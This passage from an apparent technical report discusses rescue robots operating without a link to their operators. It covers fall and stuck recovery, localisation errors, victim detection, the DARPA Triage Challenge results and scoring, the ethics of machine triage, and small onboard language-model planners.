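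In *Training and Simulation of Quadrupedal Robot in Adaptive Stair Climbing and Descending*, Huang, Huang and Hou (2026) studied stair climbing for robots working in indoor fires. They trained a simulated Unitree Go2, a smaller robot, first on pyramids of steps and then on realistic indoor staircases. In the second stage, the policy learned to follow the centre line of the stairs while climbing, so it handled both route-following and footwork without a separate route planner.

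*Stand, Walk, Navigate* (2025) reports 100,000 simulated trials in which a wheeled four-legged robot tried to get up after a fall. It succeeded in up to 93.4% of trials on flat ground and an average of 90.0% on irregular terrain, which included stairs with steps of up to 40 cm and slopes of up to 45 degrees. It did worst on ground broken into blocks with height differences of up to 20 cm, the terrain most like rubble. The researchers suggest that this was partly because the policy had no camera or lidar data.

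All three projects report results from simulation, and stairs are much more regular than a collapsed wall. Real rubble can roll, crumble or trap a foot, as the railway track trapped the CERBERUS robot's foot at SubT. Frey and colleagues say that robots increasingly manage rough and broken terrain, but still lack the understanding of their surroundings needed to place their feet carefully. A person can see that a stone is loose and avoid it. Frey and colleagues also say that proving a learned walking policy is safe remains an open problem, which is one reason to use a simpler runtime monitor to supervise it.

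### Getting unstuck and getting up

CoSTAR's NeBula software detects a stuck robot by comparing its commanded speed with its measured speed. It averages the difference over a short period so that a brief jolt does not trigger an alarm. For example, if the averaging period is 10 seconds and the threshold is 0.3 m/s, the average difference for a robot commanded to move at 0.5 m/s would reach the threshold 6 seconds after the robot stopped moving. With a shorter period, the software would detect the fault sooner but would also react when the robot slowed down for a bump.

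The software first resets the planner and tries to continue, because the robot may be free to move even though the planner wrongly detects obstacles all around it. If that fails, the robot tries a preset movement. A Husky turns its wheels as if driving a figure of eight, which may free it. A wheeled robot that has tipped too far slowly reverses along the path it took. In a test on a pile of rubble in the Kentucky mine, the team forced a robot into a dangerous tilt, and it recovered.

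The comparison of speeds can miss a fault if the measured speed comes mainly from the wheels, because a robot spinning its wheels in mud appears to be moving normally. Comparing successive lidar scans would show that the robot's surroundings are not changing.

When a Spot falls, NeBula runs a set movement to bring it into a sitting position. If that fails, the software repeats it up to a fixed number of times. Once the robot is sitting, it stands up, resets its planners and carries on exploring.

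Repeated attempts to recover from a fall help if the failures are due to chance, but not if the robot is wedged. If each attempt had an independent 90% chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed 99.9% of the time. But if 5% of falls left the robot firmly wedged, no number of attempts could raise the success rate above 95%. Each attempt also uses charge and may push the robot further into a gap, so a robot that has failed several times in the same position should try a different movement.

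When NeBula runs out of recovery routines, it notifies the human supervisor and waits for instructions, but a robot that has lost contact cannot deliver that message. In CoSTAR's second preliminary run at the SubT final event, a Spot lost contact after 600 seconds and fell 80 seconds later with 22 messages about objects still unsent. Another Spot later came close enough to collect data from it, and ten of the messages reached the base.

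This rescue depended on a second robot going the right way and on the fallen robot's radio still working. A robot on its own needs a different final step. Like a robot waiting behind a blockage, it could save its charge for the radio. It could also try to get up every few minutes in case the rubble had shifted. Saving charge would give rescuers longer to receive its data, though neither measure would free a wedged robot.

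Some faults do not affect movement. NeBula also monitors its own programs and sensor drivers, and first tries restarting any that stop working. In CoSTAR's first preliminary run, a camera hardware failure disabled object detection. The robots continued to explore successfully, but the team scored one point. A cut-off robot with a broken camera should return early unless its map alone is useful enough to justify continuing. In the deciding round, by contrast, devices inside the robots' locomotion systems failed, and the team could not deploy the robots as planned.

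### Losing track of position

A robot that misjudges its position puts new obstacles in the wrong place on its map and may hit a wall while following a correct route home. CoSTAR tried to prevent this by running several odometry methods in parallel. These methods used lidar, ordinary cameras, thermal cameras, radar, wheels or foot contact with the ground, usually combined with inertial measurements. The software checked the quality of each estimate, restarted failed methods and gave more weight to those that were currently reliable.

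Gradual drift was a fairly small problem for this team. In replays of recorded missions, the mapping system had average position errors below 2 m on routes of up to 2.2 km. In the SubT final, errors were at most 0.21 m when the software combined data from all the robots and 0.38 m when it processed each robot's data separately. But the base station made the joint corrections, so a robot could not benefit from them while out of contact.

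A sudden error is more dangerous. If the software wrongly matches a corridor to one it has already mapped, it distorts the whole map to make the two line up. One false match can corrupt the positions of every robot on a shared map. CoSTAR therefore rejected matches that conflicted with the rest of the data. This check can fail in a building with identical floors, where many wrong matches can agree with one another.

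Disagreement between sensors is a useful warning but can be hard to interpret. If the wheels indicate 0.5 m/s and the lidar indicates no movement, the robot may be stuck with spinning wheels, or it may be driving normally through a smooth tunnel where every scan looks the same. A camera or radar can distinguish these cases if it can detect some detail on the walls. In smoke, lidar and cameras may fail together, and the remaining methods could all give the same wrong result.

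How a robot responds when it can no longer estimate its position depends on the type of machine. CoSTAR's drone Proxima landed automatically. A ground robot can stop and try to match its latest scan to the stored map. If it finds no match, it can replay its last few movements in reverse, but only over a short distance, because a heading error of 5 degrees puts it almost 0.9 m off course after 10 m, about the width of a door.

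### Recognising unfamiliar input

A learned program gives an answer for any input, even one that resembles nothing in its training data. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) points out that designers cannot list every new situation in advance. An operator might see that a pale surface is firefighting foam and not concrete, but a robot that has lost contact needs software that at least recognises the surface as unusual.

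One method, the isolation forest, finds unusual readings by repeatedly dividing the data at random values of randomly chosen measurements. An unusual reading has few similar neighbours, so it takes fewer divisions to separate it from the rest than an ordinary reading does. CoSTAR used an isolation forest on data from Spot's joints, but only to find unusual moments for people to label as training data for the slip detector.

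Another method is to train several networks separately and compare their answers. The answers often differ on unfamiliar ground but should be similar on familiar ground, because the training data led all the networks to similar results there. The networks can still all give the same wrong answer with high confidence, especially if they were trained on the same pictures.

False alarms limit both methods. Suppose a detector flags 95% of unfamiliar images and 5% of familiar ones. If one image in 50 is unfamiliar, only 28% of its alarms are correct, and a robot that stopped at each alarm would make little progress. In a badly damaged building, where half the images might be unfamiliar, 95% of the alarms would be correct, but the robot would stop at about half the images.

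A better response is to treat an alarm as extra uncertainty. In STEP's formula, the software could raise σ for the cells shown in the unfamiliar image. The robot would then avoid those cells if it had a good alternative, and cross them if every other route was worse. It might still avoid safe ground that looks unfamiliar. It might also cross dangerous ground that looks familiar, such as a carpet lying over a hole, because neither method would raise an alarm.

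## Finding and triaging people without a human check

A robot that has lost contact with its operators has to assess people as well as terrain, starting with whether an unclear shape in the camera image is a person. Some systems also perform triage, which means sorting injured people by how urgently they need treatment. A mistake about a person can be worse than losing the robot on bad ground, because someone may die if rescuers pass by a room the robot has wrongly marked as empty or a casualty it has wrongly marked as dead.

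### How sensors detect people

Most robots look for people with a colour camera and a neural network trained on labelled pictures. The network gives each possible person in an image a score, and the software reports those above a threshold. With a lower threshold, the robot finds more people but produces more false alarms.

The training pictures usually show most of a person's body, with skin and clothing in their normal colours. In a collapse, only a hand or a shoe may be visible, and dust turns skin, cloth and concrete the same grey. Even people find this hard, and the rescuers in New York identified only one of three sets of remains in a video frame. But people who see a shoe can infer that there may be a leg. Joshua Gaus, an engineer on the University of Maryland's RoboScout team, says in the university's *Robot-Assisted Triage* that robots miss cases that were not in their training data,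 while humans are good at recognising them. Engineers can cover parts of the people in the training pictures or recolour them grey, but this only prepares the network for the kinds of covering they thought of.

A thermal camera works in the dark. Bare skin at about 33°C stands out against a floor at 15°C, but a layer of dust or a wet coat soon cools to nearly the temperature of its surroundings. The contrast may disappear near a fire or on sun-heated concrete. Thermal cameras can't detect body heat through concrete or window glass, so they are little help in finding someone who is fully buried.

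Microphones can pick up shouting or tapping from a person hidden from the cameras. The robot has to stop its motors to listen, and an unconscious person may make no sound. A carbon dioxide sensor can detect breathing in an enclosed space, because exhaled air contains about 4% carbon dioxide, roughly a hundred times as much as fresh air. However, fires and engines also produce the gas, and a draught may carry it away from the victim.

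Radar can detect the movement of a chest through some kinds of rubble. When the chest moves by a distance d, the reflected wave's phase shifts by

4πd/λ,

where λ is the wavelength. At 1 GHz, the wavelength is 30 cm, so a 5 mm breath shifts the phase by 12 degrees. At 10 GHz the shift is 120 degrees and much easier to measure, but these shorter waves penetrate wet concrete less well. Steel blocks both. The robot also has to keep still, because if its own body sways by 5 mm, the shift is just as large as the one from the breath.

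Each sensor misses different people, which is a good reason to carry several. RoboScout's robots have colour and thermal cameras, radar and microphones, according to Herschbach (2026).

### Deciding that a room is clear

A robot that finds nobody in a room has not shown that the room is empty. Suppose the chance p that a room contains a victim is 30% before the search, and the robot detects a victim who is there with probability d = 70%. If there are no false alarms, the chance of a victim after an empty search is

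p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)] = 0.09 / 0.79,

or about 11%. A second empty search brings it below 4%, but only if its mistakes are independent of those in the first search.

In rubble, the misses from repeated searches often aren't independent. Suppose a slab completely hides 25% of victims from the camera, and the camera finds 93% of the rest. It still detects about 70% overall, so the first search again leaves an 11% chance that a victim is there. A second search only lowers that to almost 10%, because nearly everyone the camera missed the first time is behind a slab. More searches from the same place could never lower it below 9.7%. A radar that detects only 60% of victims would be a better choice for the second search if its misses were unrelated to the camera's.

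| Second search of the same room | Chance that it finds someone | Chance of a victim if it finds nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Camera again, independent misses | 8% | 3.7% |
| Camera again, 25% of victims hidden from it | 2% | 9.8% |
| Radar with a 60% detection rate, independent of the camera | 7% | 4.9% |

Searching a new room with the same 30% prior has a 21% chance of finding a victim, so a robot with limited battery charge should usually move on after one search. That is not a reason to mark the first room as clear. If the robot marked 20 rooms as clear after one search each, about two would contain a victim on average. The robot can easily return to a room while it still has charge, but rescuers who cross a room off their list may never come back to it.

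The robot should therefore record which parts of the room it saw, with which sensors and when, and let the people who read the record decide whether to call the room clear. They may know things that change the result. If the room was a storeroom at night, with a 5% prior, one search that finds no one lowers the probability that someone is there to less than 2%. If dust has cut the detection rate from 70% to 40%, the original 30% prior falls only to 20%. A robot can't measure its detection rate during a mission because it doesn't know whom it has missed, so it has to rely on figures from trials. Those figures will be too high if the casualties in the trials were easier to see than those in the mission.

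### The DARPA Triage Challenge, 2023–2026

The DTC held three annual events to test how well machines assess casualties. DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events* dates the effort to 2022, although the teams' kick-off meeting was in November 2023. Robots and drones took part in the Systems competition. A separate Data competition was for algorithms that predict from hospital records which patients need life-saving treatment. A Virtual competition with simulated patients ended after the first year.

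DART had the top score at the first event, in Perry, Georgia, in autumn 2024, with 92.5 for an all-drone system from the research organisation Battelle. Coordinated Robotics scored 84 and RoboScout 73. Six of the eleven teams scored zero in at least two of their three runs. DARPA (2024) attributed success mainly to fast and accurate recognition of injuries such as severe bleeding and blocked airways.

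The second event, in 2025, added smoke, darkness and casualties who were partly or completely hidden, some perhaps under a shallow layer of rubble. One course represented a C-130 aircraft crash and the other a night ambush. DART won again with 728 points to RoboScout's 630, but came fourth on the night course. The University of Maryland's *UMD's Team RoboScout Delivers Again* reports that RoboScout received an award for finding the most casualties. The rankings varied so much by course and task that a good overall score was a poor guide to how a system would do at a particular site.

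The scoring in 2025 also encouraged guessing. According to DARPA's *Systems Competition*, a correct answer on whether a casualty had severe bleeding earned 4 points and a wrong one lost 2. A robot that guessed at random would have gained an average of one point per casualty, more than if it had left the answer out.

#### The 2026 rules

For the final event, DARPA treated triage and navigation separately. The software had to locate people, assess their health and assign their triage categories without human intervention. Team members could not mark an interesting part of an image, take a photo, or confirm or reject a category the software proposed. Even the supervisor at the base station could not submit a report by hand.

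The rules for navigation were looser. Operators could take over the driving, but to qualify for the main contest, a team had to navigate autonomously for at least 60% of the time in each of three component tests. DARPA measured this with a clock that ran whenever a team member entered a zone around the controls, and counted at least one second each time. The clock did not measure how hard the driving was, so an operator could take over on every staircase and leave the open ground to the robot.

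Human judgement could also influence the search. The rules counted positioning sensors as navigation, and operators could watch live video while driving. As written, the rules would have let an operator who noticed a foot under a beam steer the robot towards it, as long as the software then identified the casualty. The robots also had a wireless network for sending data and receiving commands. The DTC therefore tested whether software could assess casualties without a human check, but not whether robots could find them while out of contact with their operators. SubT had come closer to testing that, though it used mannequins instead of people.

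#### The component tests

DARPA called the four component tests "gates". Each had a $12,500 prize, which a team could win only if it met a minimum standard.

| Gate | Task | Minimum for the prize | 2026 winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find and locate casualties within 15 minutes | 60% of casualties found, with 60% autonomous navigation | DART |
| 2 | Sort casualties at known positions within 5 minutes | 60% of categories correct | DART |
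| 3 | Identify injuries, alertness and evacuation priority | 60% of evacuation priorities correct | DART |
| 4 | Measure heart and breathing rates | Both correct for three casualties | RoboScout |

DARPA lists the winners and prizes but not their scores. To win both prizes, DART had to find at least 60% of the casualties at Gate 1 and put at least 60% into the right category at Gate 2, so it could have gotten up to 40% wrong at each gate.

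The Gate 1 score rewarded early finds. Apart from rounding and a minimum of zero, it was

100 × Σ(Lᵢ − 0.5Kᵢ) / (C × T),

where Lᵢ is the number of casualties found by the end of interval i, Kᵢ is the number of false reports by then, C is the total number of casualties and T is the number of five-second intervals. On a course with 20 casualties, each was worth 5 points if a team found them immediately, 3.3 points after five minutes and 1 point after twelve.

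A false report cost half as much as a correct one would have earned at the same moment. If the software believed with probability p that a shape was a person, reporting it paid off on average when

p > 0.5(1 − p),

which means when p was above one third. A rescue team would want a different threshold. If each report sends people under an unstable roof, one in three is too low. If a report only sends another robot for a closer look, one in three may be too high.

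At Gate 3, the penalty for a wrong evacuation priority was the same as for a missing one, so a system had no reason to leave a doubtful case blank. A robot that has lost contact with its operators needs to be able to record a priority as unknown, because nobody is there to notice that the answer was a guess.

#### Robots and medics together

The four best teams from the gates went on to the human-machine teaming runs, where their robots worked with medics. The robots started ten minutes before the medics. The simulated condition of badly injured casualties worsened until a medic reached them or they "died". The medics saw the robots' findings on a phone or tablet and chose whom to treat.

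How quickly the machines found casualties and how quickly they triaged them each counted for 25% of the score. The share of urgent casualties whom medics treated in time counted for 20%, and two measures of evacuation decisions made up the remaining 30%. A team received 15 extra points if its robots navigated autonomously for at least 60% of the run. Most of the score depended on the machines, but medics made every treatment decision.

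### The finals of November 2026

The finals took place from 5 to 13 November 2026 at Disaster City, a training centre near College Station, Texas. About 500 trained volunteers, chosen from some 8,000 applicants, played the casualties. They wore make-up wounds and fake blood. The organisers had warmed the blood so that it would cool on the ground as real blood does, which mattered because many of the robots had thermal cameras. Much of Infobae's *Un equipo universitario ganó USD 1,5 millones con perros robot y drones* (2026) and UA.News' *У США університетська команда виграла $1,5 млн у конкурсі оборонного агентства* comes from Ars Technica's report on the finals.

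In the semi-finals, two medics worked with each team's robots in 25-minute scenarios. The daytime scenario simulated a tornado strike on an open-air market, with 54 casualties in buildings, basements and cars, and the night scenario simulated an attack on a military base. RoboScout beat DART in the championship run to win the $1.5 million grand prize, and DART won $500,000 for second place.

RoboScout's drones surveyed open ground, and three Spot robots searched inside buildings and under vehicles. To measure a pulse, a Spot pointed a high-resolution camera at the person's forehead and cheeks, where each heartbeat slightly changes the colour of the skin. The software converted these changes into a spectrum of frequencies and looked for the strongest peak. A peak at 1.2 Hz, for instance, means 72 beats a minute. With ten seconds of video, a basic version of this method can only separate frequencies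 about 0.1 Hz apart, or 6 beats a minute, but DARPA accepted errors of up to 5 beats a minute. Thirty seconds of video improves the resolution to 2 beats a minute, and at Gate 4 robots could ask volunteers to keep still for up to 30 seconds. A 3D camera measured breathing from the movement of the chest.

The software then combined these observations with statistics from real trauma cases to calculate each person's evacuation priority. The team identified three casualties who at first seemed stable but were getting worse from simulated internal bleeding. This was harder than recognising an open wound because a camera can't detect internal bleeding directly.

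RoboScout and its medics found all 54 casualties that DARPA had placed, while a comparison group of medics without robots found about half. This is the best evidence from the finals that robots help, but it is hard to turn into an error rate. Neither Infobae nor UA.News reports the number of comparison runs or how long those medics had. The result also doesn't measure the robots alone, since a medic may have found someone they missed. Luck can also contribute to a perfect run, since a system with an independent 5% chance of missing each person would still find all 54 in about one run in 16.

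RoboScout's operators drove the robots manually for almost 40% of each run, or nearly ten minutes of a 25-minute run, just under the limit for the autonomy bonus. The robots could also move autonomously, so the team may have used manual driving as much as the rules allowed. But the robots won with a communication link and often with a person at the controls, so the result doesn't show how many casualties they would have found without contact.

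DART's three gate prizes make the results even harder to interpret. The team with the best results for finding, sorting and assessing casualties lost the grand prize to one that combined its robots and medics better. Herschbach quotes DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, as saying that some teams did really well at identifying victims and some at triage or evacuation. A robot that has lost contact can't draw on the medics' strengths, so the gate results may be more relevant here than the grand prize.

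### From simulated injuries to real ones

Jeremy Pamplin, the DARPA programme manager, warned that the teams still needed to check their models on data from real trauma patients, because they had trained them mostly in simulated conditions. RoboScout used more than 4,000 colour images and 1,000 thermal and 3D images of injured people. Collecting more was difficult because the contest rules allowed self-funded teams to use only the human data DARPA provided, and DARPA-funded teams needed permission to use any more.

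A network trained on make-up wounds may learn to recognise the make-up. Volunteers with the same kind of painted burn also tend to look more alike than real patients do. A volunteer playing someone close to death still has healthy circulation, whereas heavy blood loss makes the body restrict blood flow to the skin, so the colour change that reveals the pulse is likely to be weakest in the people who most need help. Dust on the face would weaken it further or hide it.

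The DTC counted a casualty as deceased if they were unresponsive and had no detectable vital signs. "Unresponsive" meant that they did not move their limbs and made no sound after two spoken prompts. Whether a casualty met this definition of death therefore depended on how well the sensors worked. An unresponsive person with a detected pulse had evacuation priority 1, the highest. If the robot missed the pulse and breathing, the same person was recorded as dead and dropped to priority 4, the lowest.

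Suppose half of the unresponsive people at a site are dead, and the robot misses all vital signs in 10% of those who are alive. One in eleven of the people it records as dead will then be alive. A robot that keeps its distance can't correct the mistake by feeling for a pulse, as a medic can. A record of "no signs of life detected", with the time and the sensors used, would be more accurate than "dead" and would give rescuers a reason to check.

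### The dispute over machine triage

The case for machine triage starts with the shortage of responders for incidents with mass casualties, which Elenberg, one of the DTC competitors, describes in eWeek's *Inside DARPA’s High-Stakes Challenge to Build Life-Saving Robots*. Several robots can examine different people at once, which matters because a person with severe bleeding may need treatment within five minutes. In DARPA's announcement of the 2025 results, Pamplin also called today's triage methods "time consuming and fragile". Software applies the same rules to every casualty because it doesn't get tired or distracted by whoever is loudest.

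This argument is stronger in one respect for a robot that has lost contact, because no medic can see the victim and the robot's assessment is usually the only one available. A rough assessment with a position may be much better than an empty space on the map, but only if people treat it as rough. A false record of death can be worse than no record, since it gives rescuers a reason not to go to the victim.

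A robot's consistency can also make its errors less fair. Suppose a medic misjudges 15 casualties out of 100 at random, while a robot misjudges only 10, all of them among the 20 covered in dust. The robot is more accurate overall, but someone covered in dust has a 50% chance of being misjudged. A second robot running the same software would often repeat the mistake, just as a second search with the same camera can miss the same person.

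Errors may also be more common for some people than others. Skin pigment absorbs light, so the colour signal from the pulse tends to be fainter in darker skin. A deaf person, a small child or someone who speaks another language may not respond to two spoken prompts, and if they also can't move, the robot may record them as unresponsive. That mistake moves them up the evacuation list if the robot detects their pulse, possibly ahead of someone in greater need, or to the bottom if it misses the pulse. An average accuracy figure would hide these differences, so developers should report separate results for different groups, including people partly covered by dust or rubble.

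It is harder to say who is responsible when nobody confirms the result. In the DTC, medics could look at a casualty's picture and decide. With a cut-off robot, the developers who set the detection threshold, the agency that accepted the test results and the commander who sent the robot in have made the important choices before it leaves. It would be unreasonable to blame an operator for a category they couldn't see, but they can still be responsible for sending the robot where its software was known to work badly. DARPA's ban on human confirmation made sense for a contest meant to measure the software, but it isn't a reason for rescuers to skip confirmation when they have a link.

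### Recording a priority, acting on it and leaving

How much these objections matter depends on what the robot does with its assessment. If it only records a priority, rescuers can check the record when they receive it. DARPA required a picture with every report, which makes this check possible. But people may act on a record very quickly. Tucker (2026) describes a RoboScout rehearsal of a 13-vehicle pile-up, in which red, yellow and black pins appeared on the medics' map. Before they entered the site, one medic had divided the first patients by number between himself and his partner.

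A recorded priority also goes out of date. The DTC's most urgent category was for people who needed treatment for bleeding within five minutes. If a robot that has lost contact finds such a person ten minutes from the nearest signal, its report will arrive too late for that treatment. By then the person may have died, or the bleeding may have stopped. An observation such as "heavy bleeding from the left leg at 14:05" remains true even if the "urgent" label no longer applies. For someone who is trapped but stable, the category is likely to stay accurate for longer.

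When a robot without contact uses its triage priorities to choose whom to approach next, or where to leave its only water bottle, nobody can correct the choice before it takes effect. Maryland Today's *Robots to the Rescue* reports that researchers expect future systems could weigh injuries against medical resources, attach sensors to people and move them to safety. Moving someone is the most serious of these actions because it could make a spinal injury permanent. A robot without contact should need much stronger evidence to move a person than to mark their location on a map. A nearby fire might justify moving them, since leaving them there would be more dangerous.

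Leaving a victim raises a separate problem, even if the robot's assessment is correct. Leaving to report is for the victim's sake, but leaving to look for others risks the victim's chances for the sake of other people's, because the unreported find is lost if the robot breaks down. The calculation for finds of unequal value also favoured returning as soon as the robot found a living victim, so it supports the same choice as the duty to that person.

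When an injury is urgent and the nearest signal is far away, a robot can sometimes help more by staying with the person than by leaving at once to call for help. A robot with two-way audio might talk a bleeding person through pressing on the wound. If the nearest signal is 15 minutes away, staying for the first few minutes to do this may save them, while leaving at once almost certainly won't bring help in time. If the person is trapped but stable and the signal is a few minutes away, the robot should go and call for help. If a robot can't tell these cases apart, the rescue team needs to give it a default before it leaves radio range.

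In Tucker's account, one of the robots told a bloodied volunteer that it had to assess others and that a medic would be there soon. That was fair, because two medics were waiting at the edge of the site. A cut-off robot can't promise that a medic will come soon, because its report may not get through. It could truthfully say that it has recorded the person's position and is going to find a signal. It could also record a message from them, and leave a light or a radio relay behind if it carries one.

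A conscious person may still refuse a robot's help, even when they badly need it. UNIAN's *Перша у світі бойова місія без людини* cites a Ukrainian platoon commander who admitted that wounded soldiers don't always agree to evacuation by ground robot. A robot should respect that refusal because it concerns what happens to their own bodies. If someone begs the robot to stay, it can explain why it is leaving, but it should not need permission to go for help, since other people may need it too and the person's own rescue may depend on its report. An unconscious person can't consent. Medics normally assume that such a person would want treatment, which easily justifies looking at them and measuring their breathing, but is a much weaker reason for a machine to move them with no medic to ask.

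## Language models and learned planners on board

Rescuers give instructions in words, such as "check the stairwell first, but keep out of the boiler room if it looks unsafe". A behaviour tree can't use that instruction unless a programmer has already written a rule for it, and once the link is lost, nobody can rephrase it for the robot. A large language model (LLM) may be able to interpret the instruction. An LLM is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), so it can draw on general knowledge that nobody programmed into the robot, such as where stairs usually are in a building. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images as well as text.

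### What language adds

A VLM can compare an image with a phrase not chosen in advance, while an ordinary detector recognises only the categories in its training labels. In a test described in *WildOS* (2026), a real robot received the query "NASA logo" and a rough position to head for. It left an alley, turned onto the main road and stopped under the sign after about 150 m. A rescue team could send a robot to an exit sign or a door marked "plant room" in the same way, but one run towards a large outdoor sign is little evidence that a robot could find broken or dusty signs.

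A model can also suggest a way out when the robot gets stuck. In *WayFinder* (2026), a program detects that the robot has stopped making progress and prompts a multimodal model for a new waypoint. In four simulated environments, with the whole map known, the recovery rate was 26–60% with a 4-billion-parameter model and 48–78% with a 27-billion-parameter model. The new waypoints sometimes did harm, diverting the robot from a workable route or causing a new failure in up to 10% of cases.

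LLMs are too slow to steer a robot directly. Gammelli and colleagues give typical rates of about 10 updates a second for a drone's trajectory planner and 200 for its flight controller, whereas an LLM often needs several seconds for one answer. Most systems therefore use the LLM to choose among skills that engineers have already built, and use faster software to control the movement.

### From sensor data to a plan

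SPINE is a planner of this kind for loosely worded missions. Ravichandran, Hounie and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling On-device Language Models for Robot Planning with Minimal Human Intervention*, tested it on a wheeled robot and a drone. One of their indoor missions was "Is the path to the exit clear?", which SPINE could handle as follows:

1. The robot builds a map from lidar and camera data, and detection software labels the objects it recognises.
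2. A program writes the map as text. It lists places the robot can reach, objects, the connections between places, and where each object is visible from.
3. The LLM receives this text with the mission. It returns the main goal, the relevant part of the map, its reasoning and a plan.
4. The plan can use only five skills: go to a place, search a place for objects, explore within a given radius, inspect an object, or end the mission with an answer. Here the LLM might choose to search the corridor that leads to the exit.
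5. The navigation software carries out the plan. If the robot finds an overturned cabinet, the program adds it to the map and the LLM plans again, perhaps to inspect the cabinet.
6. If the cabinet blocks the corridor, the program deletes that connection. The LLM can then look for another route or answer that the path is blocked.

After a lost link, the answer in the last step becomes another unreported find.

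SPINE normally uses GPT-4o, which runs on remote computers. To replace it, Ravichandran and colleagues used GPT-4o to generate places and missions, hid part of each place, and recorded the plans it produced as the simulated robot uncovered the rest. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 3,200 of these examples. The new model needs less than 5 GB of memory.

Over 45 missions, the small model succeeded 13.5% of the time before this training and 92% afterwards, compared with 98% for GPT-4o. On loosely worded missions that required exploring new ground, the trained model succeeded 75% of the time and GPT-4o 83%. With so few missions, the gap between the two models is uncertain, but the training clearly helped. When the training examples included runs that GPT-4o had failed to finish, success in a smaller test fell from 90.9% to 45.5%, partly because the small model learned to repeat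 actions that had no effect.

*From Language to Action* (2026) reports that models eight times as large, with around 24 billion parameters, could not produce coherent sequences of actions in early tests. Specific training can evidently do a lot to compensate for a model's smaller size. Nobody has shown that the benefits of this training carry over to a collapsed building, where the connections between places may differ from anything in the training examples.

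### Language-guided search

Ravanbakhsh and Moradi (2026), in *Cognitive Multi-Agent Search and Rescue*, use an LLM to guide two drones and two ground robots through a simulated disaster. Their method, a form of hierarchical reinforcement learning, trains policies at two levels. The upper policy chooses a strategy, such as reconnaissance, victim search or hazard avoidance, and the lower policies choose each robot's movements. This makes rare rewards easier to learn from, because a robot may make hundreds of movements but only a few choices of strategy before it reaches a victim. The LLM converts the operator's instructions into priorities and hazards for the upper policy. One instruction was to prioritize victims near a collapsed factory and avoid a chemical spill to the north.

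Each method trained for 2,000 episodes in each of 20 runs.

| Method | Victims rescued, five scenarios | Area covered |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels with language | 88–92% | 92.5% |
| Two levels without language | 65–70% | 78.2% |
| One level without language | 55–62% | 63.4% |

The comparison favours the language-guided team because its instructions can contain facts about victims and hazards that a team without language input never receives. A fairer comparison would have given the other team those facts in the form of map coordinates. The language-guided team adjusted its strategy within a few steps in only about 70–72% of the cases tested, compared with about 50% without language, although Ravanbakhsh and Moradi describe its adaptation to new instructions as immediate.

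Their results also suggest how much a lost link would reduce performance. Without language, performance fell to about 62% of the full system's. Without the shared store of information that the robots use to coordinate, it fell to about 55%. A cut-off robot could lose both, because it would receive neither new instructions nor its teammates' observations. The test took place in a two-dimensional simulation that did not model battery limits or partial sensor failures, so the rescue rates are not a forecast for real sites.

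*FARE* (Liao, Lv and colleagues, 2026), a system for a single robot, has gone further towards real use. A person describes the site in a few words, and an LLM turns the description into a fixed list of properties, such as corridor width and the likelihood of dead ends, and then into a strategy, such as how readily to backtrack. The LLM uses this strategy to choose distant waypoints on a simplified map, while a policy trained by reinforcement learning picks each short move. The robot explored more efficiently than existing methods in simulation, and the researchers also ran it in a real building of 200 by 130 m. This suits a robot that will lose contact, because the person gives the description beforehand. But if the building has partly collapsed since anyone last saw the inside, the strategy will be based on a wrong description.

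Adding an LLM can also make a robot perform worse. In *Onboard Lightweight LLM Reasoning for Human-Aware Safe UAV Navigation*, Cai, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a very small LLM to judge whether an object was likely to move and how much room a drone should leave around it. In a simulated field with a person walking near the landing pad, a drone with an ordinary planner landed successfully in 34% of 50 trials. With the LLM added, success dropped to 6%, because wrong or badly formatted answers disrupted the planner. It rose to 96% when the researchers gave the LLM relevant safety notes and restricted its answers to a fixed format.

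In a second simulation, a flight through a town, the full system cut collisions from 1.35 to 0.45 per run. But the drone never consulted the LLM in flight, because it encountered only people, cars and trucks, and the software had stored the LLM's answers for those in advance. The result supports leaving more room around people, but it doesn't show that the LLM can reason about something unfamiliar, as a robot would need it to do after losing contact with its operators.

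### Memory, power and response time

A robot that uses a remotely hosted model loses access to it when the link fails. *A Semantic Autonomy Framework for VLM-Integrated Indoor Mobile Robots* (2026) describes robots that navigate with on-board software but rely on a networked workstation for language processing. Without the connection, such a robot could still drive to a goal it already had, but it could not use language to interpret a new situation.

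A degraded link may be too slow for a drone to use a remote model. Cai and colleagues' drone could send about 100 kbit/s, so sending one small image would take around 8 seconds, and remote models took another 1.6–2.8 seconds on average to answer. They ran everything on the drone instead. An 8 GB computer could not hold the language model, camera software and navigation in memory together, so they used a 16 GB board that weighs about 180 g and is rated at 25 W.

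That power use shortens a small robot's running time. In *SLoSa* (2026), three compact planning models on a larger board, the Jetson AGX Orin, drew 18–26 W on average and needed 3.9–11.5 GB of memory. A robot that normally runs for an hour on a 200 Wh battery would last about 53 minutes if it drew an extra 25 W continuously. Running the model only at junctions or after a failure would recover most of the lost time.

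Response times vary far more than power. *DynaHMRC* (2026) compares local and remote models that plan for a team of robots, and *LocalNav* (2026) measures a remote model that guides a search for objects. *LiteNWM* (2026) tests NWM-S, a world model that ranks possible movements by predicting what the camera would see after each.

| Model | Where it ran | Average response | Distance travelled at 0.5 m/s |
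|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion parameters (Cai and colleagues) | Jetson Orin NX | 0.8 s | 0.4 m |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters (*DynaHMRC*) | Jetson AGX Orin | 12.4 s | 6.2 m |
| GPT-4o (*DynaHMRC*) | Remote | 6.1 s | 3.0 m |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (*LocalNav*) | Remote | 10.9 s | 5.4 m |
| NWM-S, one ranking (*LiteNWM*) | Jetson Orin | 692.7 s | 346 m |

A robot can stand still for 12 seconds at a junction without much harm. But the 11.5 minutes that the world model takes would use up most of the longest time out of contact that CERBERUS allowed in the SubT final, so researchers are developing lighter versions.

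Language models can run at very different speeds on boards with the same name. The Qwen3 model in *DynaHMRC* produced 27 tokens a second on an AGX Orin, while the models in *SLoSa*, including the same one, produced 3.6–5.0 on a version of that board. A 100-token plan would take less than 4 seconds at the first rate and 20–28 seconds at the second. Software and settings probably explain much of the difference, so engineers need to measure the response time on the finished robot, with its mapping and camera programs running. Newer hardware will shorten response times. In *ReactiveBFM* (2026), a learned movement planner for humanoid robots took 196 milliseconds on a Jetson Orin and 38 on the newer Jetson Thor.

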